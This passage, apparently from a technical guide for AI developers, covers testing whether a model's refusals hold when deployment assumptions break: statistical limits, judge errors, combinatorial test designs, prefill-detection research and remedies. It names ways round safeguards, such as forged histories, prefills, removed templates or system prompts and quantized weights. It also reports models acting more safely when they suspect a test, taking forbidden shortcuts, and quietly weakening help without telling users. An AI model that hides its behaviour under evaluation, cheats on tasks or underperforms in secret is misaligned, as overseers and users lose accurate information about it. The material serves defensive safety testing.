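Suppose the model gives no harmful replies to 300 requests in the altered configuration. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a harm rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a clean result still allows a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. A useful shortcut for n requests with no failures is

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer therefore needs about 3,000 clean results to support a limit of 0.1%. A single harmful reply among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If a service receives 50,000 harmful requests a month, a 1% rate means 500 harmful replies.

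Whether 300 clean results are enough depends on the margin. If the harm rate in c_A is at most 1%, it can be at most one percentage point above the rate in c₀. The assumption is therefore idle at a margin of three points, but the test is inconclusive at a margin of half a point.

The calculation also treats the requests as independent draws from D. If the 300 requests consist of 30 requests with ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings of a request alike, the upper limit is closer to 10%.

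Testing more assumptions makes at least one false alarm more likely. Alder's register has 13 rows. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Calculating more upper limits likewise makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. For all 13 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, Alder can allow each one only a thirteenth of the 5% chance of error. The limit from 300 clean results then rises from 1.0% to about 1.8%.

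### When an average hides the worst requests

Even a precise average can conceal a serious failure on a few requests. Entesari and Fazlyab prove a simple version of this. Let Z be how much worse the model has become on a randomly chosen request, with Z never below zero. Let μ be the largest acceptable average, and τ a larger value that would be unacceptable on any one request. For any share α with ατ < μ, it is possible that

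average of Z ≤ μ, while Z > τ on at least a share α of requests

In the proof, all the damage falls on that share. For example, if the harm rate rises by 60 percentage points on 8% of harmful requests and not at all on the others, the average rise is 4.8 points. A developer who allows an average rise of up to five points would accept the change, although the model now usually helps with those requests.

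The Qwen experiment is a modest real example. A classifier estimated the probability that each of the model's replies to 700 harmful requests was harmful, and Entesari and Fazlyab counted those above 0.4 as harmful. Fine-tuning on safe replies lowered the share of harmful replies, but the 90th percentile of the probabilities, the cutoff for the worst tenth of replies, rose slightly from 0.707 to 0.738.

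That rise is weak evidence on its own, because the same percentile varied by about 0.04 between repeated runs of the researchers' method in one comparison, and the classifier's confidence doesn't measure how much damage a reply could do. For the other two models they tested, fine-tuning on safe replies worsened both the harm rate and the reported percentile, so the average was enough to reveal the problem.

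Entesari and Fazlyab propose a chance constraint, which limits how often a large deterioration may occur. They apply it to the training loss, but a tester can apply the same idea to replies. If h(c) is the harm rate for one request in configuration c, the requirement is

share of requests with h(c_A) − h(c₀) > τ must be at most α

Checking this takes several replies per request. Collecting 20 replies to each of 300 requests in both configurations means 12,000 replies. The requests that look worst will include some that look bad only by chance, so the developer should test them all again with new replies before concluding anything about them.

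### Errors by the judge

Using the same judge for both configurations removes some errors but not all of them. Suppose the judge catches a share a of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The measured harm rate is then

measured rate = a·H + f·(1 − H)

If the judge's detection rate a and false-positive rate f are the same in both configurations, the measured difference is (a − f) times the true difference. For example, if a judge flags 80% of harmful replies and 5% of the rest, a true rise of 10 percentage points would be measured as 7.5. The direction is still right, but the smaller difference could lead the developer to conclude that safety doesn't depend on the assumption when it does.

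A judge's errors distort the comparison more if the altered configuration changes the error rate. If false alarms rise from 5% to 15% because the replies look strange, the measured harm rate rises by almost ten points even when the model has become no more dangerous. Something like this probably happened in *ChatBug* when Jiang and colleagues removed Vicuna's template. The attack success rate was 90.6% according to phrase matching but 40.4% according to Llama Guard 2. Both judges detected a large increase, but a developer deciding how much to spend on a remedy would want to know which figure was more accurate.

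Checking replies by hand is most useful for requests whose label changed between configurations, because these requests produce the whole measured difference. In Kadadekar's batching study, most of the apparent changes reviewed were judging errors. The developer should also check a random sample of the unchanged pairs, because the judge may have made the same mistake twice. Whoever checks the replies should not know which configuration each came from.

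### Testing combinations

Statisticians would call the extra effect of breaking assumptions A and B together their interaction:

I = H(c_AB) − H(c_A) − H(c_B) + H(c₀)

where c_AB breaks both. If the harm rate is 1% in the standard configuration, 2% with A broken, 3% with B broken and 30% with both broken, I is 26 points.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five settings with three levels each give 3⁵, or 243, configurations, which at 300 requests each means 72,900 replies. A pairwise design only has to include every pair of levels from different settings at least once. There are 90 such pairs, and each configuration covers ten. Nine configurations would be enough if no pair repeated, but with five settings some pairs must repeat, and the smallest design has 11. This table shows an 11-configuration design, with the standard configuration in the first row.

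| Run | Template | History | System prompt | Decoding | Weights |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | Genuine | Standard | Standard | Tested |
| 2 | Standard | Summarised | None | High temperature | Fine-tuned |
| 3 | Another model's | Genuine | None | High temperature | Four-bit |
| 4 | No role labels | Forged | Standard | High temperature | Four-bit |
| 5 | No role labels | Summarised | Customer's | Standard | Four-bit |
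| 6 | No role labels | Summarised | None | Forced format | Tested |
| 7 | Standard | Forged | Customer's | Forced format | Four-bit |
| 8 | No role labels | Genuine | Customer's | Forced format | Fine-tuned |
| 9 | Another model's | Summarised | Standard | Forced format | Fine-tuned |
| 10 | Another model's | Forged | None | Standard | Fine-tuned |
| 11 | Another model's | Forged | Customer's | High temperature | Tested |

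These runs need only 3,300 replies, but they do not replace the ten tests that change one setting at a time. When a run has a high harm rate, the developer still has to find the cause, for example by returning one setting at a time to its standard level and testing again.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three particular levels at once. There are 270 combinations of three levels from different settings, and 11 runs can cover at most 110. In this design, a forged history, a missing system prompt and four-bit weights never occur together, although someone who downloads a compressed model could easily combine them. The developer should add runs for any missing combination that it expects to be common or attractive to an attacker.

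Even when the design includes a pair, other settings in the same run can hide its effect. Run 4 combines a forged history with four-bit weights, but its high temperature and damaged template could hide the pair's effect by turning the replies into gibberish. The design also covers only the chosen levels, so one kind of forged history stands in for all the others.

### When a model notices the change

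A test can change the model's behaviour in a way that the real fault or attack would not. For example, a model may recognise that someone inserted text into its side of the conversation and reject the text for that reason. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026), by a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, studies models' ability to recognise inserted text. Its main experiment avoided harmful subjects because a model might reject a harmful passage without noticing that somebody else wrote it.

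The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about everyday choices, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They kept the eight models with at least 327 usable questions, the number needed for a 95% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%.

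The researchers then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in a complete earlier turn. They measured two outcomes:

- **Detection:** After the reply, they asked the model whether all its earlier text was its own. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning.
- **Resistance:** A judge decided whether the model's final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. A second judge from another company agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.917 out of 1).

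The table gives the percentages for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual choice.

| Where the text was | Detected | Detected but went along | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier turn | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Opus 4.5 never denied writing text that it had written. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions in its reasoning, and in about half of those cases it didn't detect the insertion. When the inserted text was at the start of its answer, it usually followed the text, even if it later identified it as foreign. Across all eight models, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

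Detection and resistance also depended on different cues. When another model rewrote the inserted text in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose by a factor of 4.7, with little clear effect on resistance. Text that argued against the model's preference raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 32, but the odds of detection by a factor of only 1.7. A model can therefore return to its usual behaviour simply because the text conflicts with its preference.

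Detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers asked and how they wrote the inserted text. With the most effective questioning, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. When the writer had five samples of Opus 4.5's real writing to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. In a separate test, 14 models were asked only to continue a conversation, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned, unprompted, that an earlier turn was not theirs.

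A further experiment used questions about ethics and goals such as gaining power, which are closer to the subject of refusals. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its detection accuracy fell almost to chance. Most of the resistance in a test with harmful text may therefore come from the model's values rather than from recognising a forgery, although this experiment did not include ordinary harmful requests.

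### Traces left by the test

Opus 4.5 detected some of the inserted reasoning because of flaws in the tests. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers write in the model's hidden reasoning, so they put the text in a visible block marked as thinking, which Opus 4.5 rarely writes for a casual question. The model cited the unusual structure in 97% of its explanations of why it thought someone had inserted reasoning.

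Another flaw did not show up in the transcripts. Inspect, AISI's testing software, had attached tags to some messages by GPT-5.2 when it reloaded saved conversations, and these tags appeared only in the raw requests sent to the next model. Opus 4.5 disowned 34% of the chat transcripts with the tags and 10% without them, and it sometimes gave the tags as its reason. On a smaller set of coding transcripts, removing the tags raised the rate from 43% to 51%.

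Detection also varied with the kind of conversation. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy (50% is chance) of 80% on coding transcripts but only 52% on chats. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the coding transcripts and 74% on the chats. Some models were more likely to label a coding transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often rely on superficial cues and may have no general ability to recognise their own writing.

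This matters for any test that forges a conversation history. If the model notices the forgery in a share q of cases, the measured harm rate is

H(c_A) = q·H₁ + (1 − q)·H₂

where H₁ is the harm rate when it notices and H₂ is the rate when it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 35%, H₁ is 2% and H₂ is 20%. The test gives 13.7%, but an attacker who forges the history more skilfully could get 20%. The error can also go the other way if the test's strange formatting confuses the model into complying.

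A developer can reduce the problem by imitating the model's own style and by comparing the raw requests in both configurations. The developer can also pass genuine conversations through the software that produces the forged ones. If the harm rate changes for the genuine conversations too, the software is part of the cause.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may also suspect that the whole conversation is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show whether the model believed it was being evaluated or behaved differently as a result.

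A small experiment suggests that telling a model its task is part of a benchmark may change its behaviour. For a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested cheating on one task, not refusals.

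Anthropic has also looked for signs of this inside the model. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), discusses the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. If the model behaved more safely when it suspected a test, the published results would be too favourable.

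A developer can estimate the effect of test awareness by running both configurations with and without a sentence that identifies the conversation as a test. Suppose breaking an assumption raises the harm rate from 1% to 6% without the sentence, but only from 1% to 2% with it. Test awareness then hides four points of the five-point increase. Even the five-point figure could be too low, because the model may already treat the conversation as a test without being told. Requests modelled on real use, with ordinary spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, would make this less likely.

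## What to do about an assumption that fails its test

When a test shows that safety depends on an assumption, a developer can enforce the assumption, train the model to stay safe without it, add a safeguard that works whether or not it holds, or disclose the problem and restrict how people use the model. The choice depends mainly on who controls whether the assumption holds.

### Four responses

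A provider can enforce an assumption by having its software reject or replace anything that would break it. For example, the server can reject a conversation that ends in an unfinished assistant turn, or place the provider's safety policy ahead of the customer's instructions, as xAI does with Grok. This works only for conditions that the software can check. The model doesn't change, so the full harm rate H(c_A) still applies to anyone who gets past the check.

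Training across violations means adding safety examples in which the assumption is false, such as harmful requests with no system prompt. It changes the weights, so it still helps after someone downloads them. But in *ChatBug* it made the model less helpful, and it may not protect against violations that the training left out.

An independent safeguard is usually a separate classifier that checks requests or replies. If it catches a share r of the harmful replies in the altered configuration, the remaining harm rate is

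H(c_A) × (1 − r)

Suppose a forged history raises the harm rate to 12%. A filter that catches 90% of harmful replies would lower it to 1.2%. If the forged history also reduces the filter's catch rate to 60%, the harm rate would be 4.8%. The developer therefore has to measure the filter's catch rate with forged histories as well as in the standard configuration.

Filters also block some harmless requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them would stop 5,000 in every million. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards made fewer of these errors than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

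If a classifier blocks a request and a fallback model answers it, the fallback model works without the first model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, none of the permitted fallback models can read that reasoning. The developer should therefore test the fallback model's refusals with that reasoning missing.

The developer can always disclose the failure by publishing the harm rate with the assumption broken and limiting its safety claim to the conditions that hold. Disclosure protects people only if someone reads it and acts on it. The developer can also restrict use through a contract or by not offering the model in some form.

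| Response | Chat app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the assumption | Yes | Yes, if the server can check it | No |
| Train across violations | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| Add an independent safeguard | Yes | Yes | Only if the operator keeps it |
| Disclose and restrict | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the restrictions depend on a licence |

### How Anthropic narrowed its interface

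In 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting several kinds of API request. The table lists the reasons given in Anthropic's developer guides, help pages and system cards.

| Change | Affected models | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| No prefills | Claude 4.6 and later | Most uses no longer need them |
| No changes to temperature, top-k or top-p | Opus 4.7 and later | None |
| Reasoning always on | Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, among others | None |
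| No forced tool use | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, among others | None |
| Reasoning tied to an unedited conversation | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and newer models | To prevent illicit distillation |

In 2025, Anthropic was still recommending that developers use prefills to get a particular format, skip introductory remarks or keep a character consistent in role play. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, newer models follow instructions well enough that most of these uses no longer require a prefill. In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also called prefills "a significant avenue for misuse" in earlier models.

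The block covers only an unfinished final turn, so callers can still write complete assistant turns earlier in the conversation. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to false turns that showed it cooperating with misuse, though less so than other models and only slightly less than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's migration guide recommends guiding the model with prompts instead of sampling settings. Customers can no longer raise the temperature above the default, so if Anthropic ran a safety test at the default, they can't exceed the temperature it tested.

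Forced tool use lets a caller require the model to call a tool, such as a search engine, instead of replying in text. Before Opus 5.5, Anthropic's documentation explained that the API did this by prefilling the reply, which prevented the model from writing any text before the call. This limited form of prefill left the model no chance to refuse in words first.

*Extended thinking*, part of Amazon's documentation for running Claude on AWS, lists forced tool use, prefills and non-default sampling settings as incompatible with reasoning. This incompatibility may be a shared technical reason why Anthropic stopped accepting all three, but it does not fully explain the changes. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills and non-default sampling settings while callers could still turn reasoning off, and its migration guide for Fable 5.1 lists the refusal of forced tool use as a change from Fable 5, whose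 reasoning was already always on.

In its audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when extended reasoning was off or effort was set to low. Keeping reasoning on removes the first condition, but callers can still lower effort, which controls how much the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort also fell from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. Even when reasoning is "always on", a model may answer an easy request directly. A developer that enforces this setting should still test the lowest effort level.

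### Reasoning tied to the conversation

Anthropic's API returns a model's reasoning as an encrypted block, which the caller sends back with the rest of the conversation on the next turn. On the affected models, the API now checks whether the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since the model produced the block. If they have, the API returns an error, unless the caller has chosen to have the block removed.

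Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page with the same title as the developer guide, explains that the check exists because editing earlier turns is a common technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning and distilling it into another model without permission. Anthropic started with accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and applied the check to every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The page mentions that distilled models can lack Anthropic's safeguards against misuse, but it does not present the check as a way to preserve Claude's own refusals.

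The check makes some edits to the history harder, but it doesn't guarantee that the history is genuine. A caller can edit the conversation and let the API drop the affected reasoning. The developer guide also allows callers to add a turn from another company's model as ordinary text. To enforce a genuine history, a developer would have to store each conversation on its own server, or sign every assistant turn and reject any without a valid signature.

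In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a summary of a research paper, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google also return reasoning in encrypted form. Encryption hides the reasoning from the caller but doesn't by itself stop the caller from changing the messages around it, so Anthropic added a separate check. A business that uses several providers has to check each interface separately, because a condition that one server enforces may be the caller's responsibility on another.

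### What enforcement costs

Most uses of a prefill have a replacement. A developer can use a separate feature to request a fixed structure, ask for an answer without an introduction, or paste an interrupted reply into a new user message. These changes still take work. ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that support for prefills had ended with no deprecation period. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a forum post, made the same complaint about the sampling settings.

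Some workarounds bring back part of the problem. ProAndMax's software turns the prefill into a system prompt instruction to start the reply in a particular way. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes another fix, in which a popular type of software for building agents adds a user message to any conversation that ends with an assistant turn. The intended prefill then becomes a completed assistant turn, which the API still accepts. A business that installs such an update has changed its configuration and should repeat its safety tests.

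Tying reasoning to an unedited history affects programs that summarise old turns, insert reminders or change the available tools during a session. Anthropic offers its own versions of these functions, including a summariser that keeps the most recent turns word for word. Callers can also drop the reasoning, but the model may then use many more tokens. Keeping the conversation unchanged does let the server reuse earlier computation, which saves money and time.

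Outside researchers also cannot use the public API to measure how the refusals of Opus 4.7 or later models change with temperature, or how those models respond to a prefill. Anthropic's automated auditor kept the ability to prefill Opus 4.6. When it did so, Anthropic told the scoring model not to count the resulting behaviour towards many of its criteria, because the public could not reproduce it. That is reasonable for a score about real-world misuse, but the score then depends on the block working. A provider could restore some of this access by giving vetted researchers accounts without the restrictions.

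### Why none of this reaches open weights

Every restriction described above is a software check on the provider's server. A person who downloads a model runs their own software, which will accept a prefill, a false history or any temperature. Even if the developer supplied a program with the same checks, that person could delete them or use another program.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can enforce conditions for its own customers. This helps ordinary users, but someone who wants harmful answers can choose another host or run the model at home.

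Before release, the developer can still train the model to stay safe when the assumption is violated, though tamper-resistant training has so far been hard to verify. The developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain changes, but a licence only gives it grounds to complain after it discovers a breach. The main decision is whether to release the weights at all, and the developer cannot reverse a release once people have copies.

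### Whether to publish the register

An attacker who reads a register with test results can see which conditions to break. If it records that a forged history raises the harm rate from 1% to 12% and that a missing system prompt has no effect, the attacker can concentrate on forging histories.

For the main assumptions, disclosing that they fail saves attackers very little work. Researchers have already published the effects of missing chat templates, prefills, sampling changes and edited weights, often with results for named models. Anthropic disclosed that false earlier turns still worked on Opus 4.6. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a product's safety should not depend on hiding such facts. Business customers are less likely than attackers to read the research, yet they control many of the deployment conditions.

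The objection is stronger when a developer discovers something new and specific, such as a pair of harmless-looking settings that together remove most refusals. In that case, the developer can publish the general condition, fix the problem and release the details later, as software companies do with security flaws. California's SB 53 similarly lets developers remove material from the documents it requires to protect public safety, if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

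A disclosure also has to be easy to find. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that the model would respond less effectively to requests about developing frontier language models. Willison explains that the model would not have told users when it did this. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers, developers and policy experts within hours. Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. A hidden restriction is a particular problem for outside testers, who could mistake its effects for the model's normal behaviour.

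### Who has to act

The developer has to run the tests, because it has the weights, the original template and a record of the configuration it used in training. After that, whoever controls a condition is best placed to maintain it. The host has to apply the right template, block forged special tokens and serve the weights it advertises. The business customer has to supply a suitable system prompt, preserve the rules in any summary of the conversation, and retest when it changes tools.

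Problems can arise when one party changes a condition without telling the next. Anthropic's API returns an error if a caller changes the temperature on Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the setting, so the request succeeds and a customer who chose a low temperature may not realise that the model is running at the default. An error is less convenient, but it shows the caller that the assumption has failed.

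The law barely covers these technical conditions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. It calls for developers of the most capable models to justify to EU regulators why the risks are acceptable, and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A register of the assumptions that a model's safety depends on would supply much of that description. The code also requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks.

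SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. A developer could probably meet this requirement with a usage policy that forbids weapons development but leaves out the system prompt its safety tests relied on. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A published framework could include a register, but a general description of the developer's testing might satisfy the law.

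Outside auditors may look more closely. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026 under the White House accord signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so nobody yet knows whether the audits will cover deployment assumptions.

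An auditor could take a sample of real requests from the server's records, compare the template, system prompt and weights with those in the safety test, and then repeat the tests for several rows of the register. Reading the company's procedures would not be enough, since the fault that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning had passed several reviews. Anthropic believes that the fault also stopped the servers from reusing earlier computation, so customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An unexplained rise in computing costs can therefore signal that the configuration has changed.

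### Two rows of Alder's register

Row 4 of Alder's register covers the system prompt. In the API test with 300 requests, removing the prompt raised the harm rate from 1% to 6%, but the result was inconclusive at a margin of three points. If Alder repeats the test with 600 new requests and gets the same proportions, the increase is still 5.0 points, but the interval is now 3.1 to 6.9. The whole interval is above the margin, so the prompt is load-bearing.

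Alder's filter was running in both tests, so the 6% is what remains after filtering. Improving the filter or training the model without the prompt might help, but both would take time. The quickest remedy is to enforce the assumption by having Alder's server add the safety part of the prompt to every API request, ahead of the customer's own text, and record that it did so.

Alder then has to test the new arrangement with a range of customers' prompts, including some that contradict the safety text. If it finds six harmful replies among 600, the upper limit at 95% confidence is just under 2%, which supports Alder's claim of at most 2%. It also has to send harmless requests to check whether the added text makes the model refuse too many of them. The register should keep the 6% figure, because it describes what would happen if the server stopped adding the text.

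Row 8 covers the weights, and Alder cannot enforce anything on the downloadable version. Suppose that, without the filter or system prompt, the 16-bit model has a harm rate of 9% and a popular four-bit version has a rate of 15%, and that the test used enough requests to show an increase of at least three points. Alder could do its safety training with the weights already compressed, as OpenAI did for most of the weights in gpt-oss, and release that version itself. People who need a small model could then download a tested one, and if Alder published a fingerprint, they could check a repackaged copy against it.

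Alder could include a filter with the files for operators who want one. Its model card should give the 9% and 15% rates, not the hosted service's 1%. None of this would stop someone from deliberately removing the refusals. If the model is too dangerous without them, Alder should keep the weights on its own servers.
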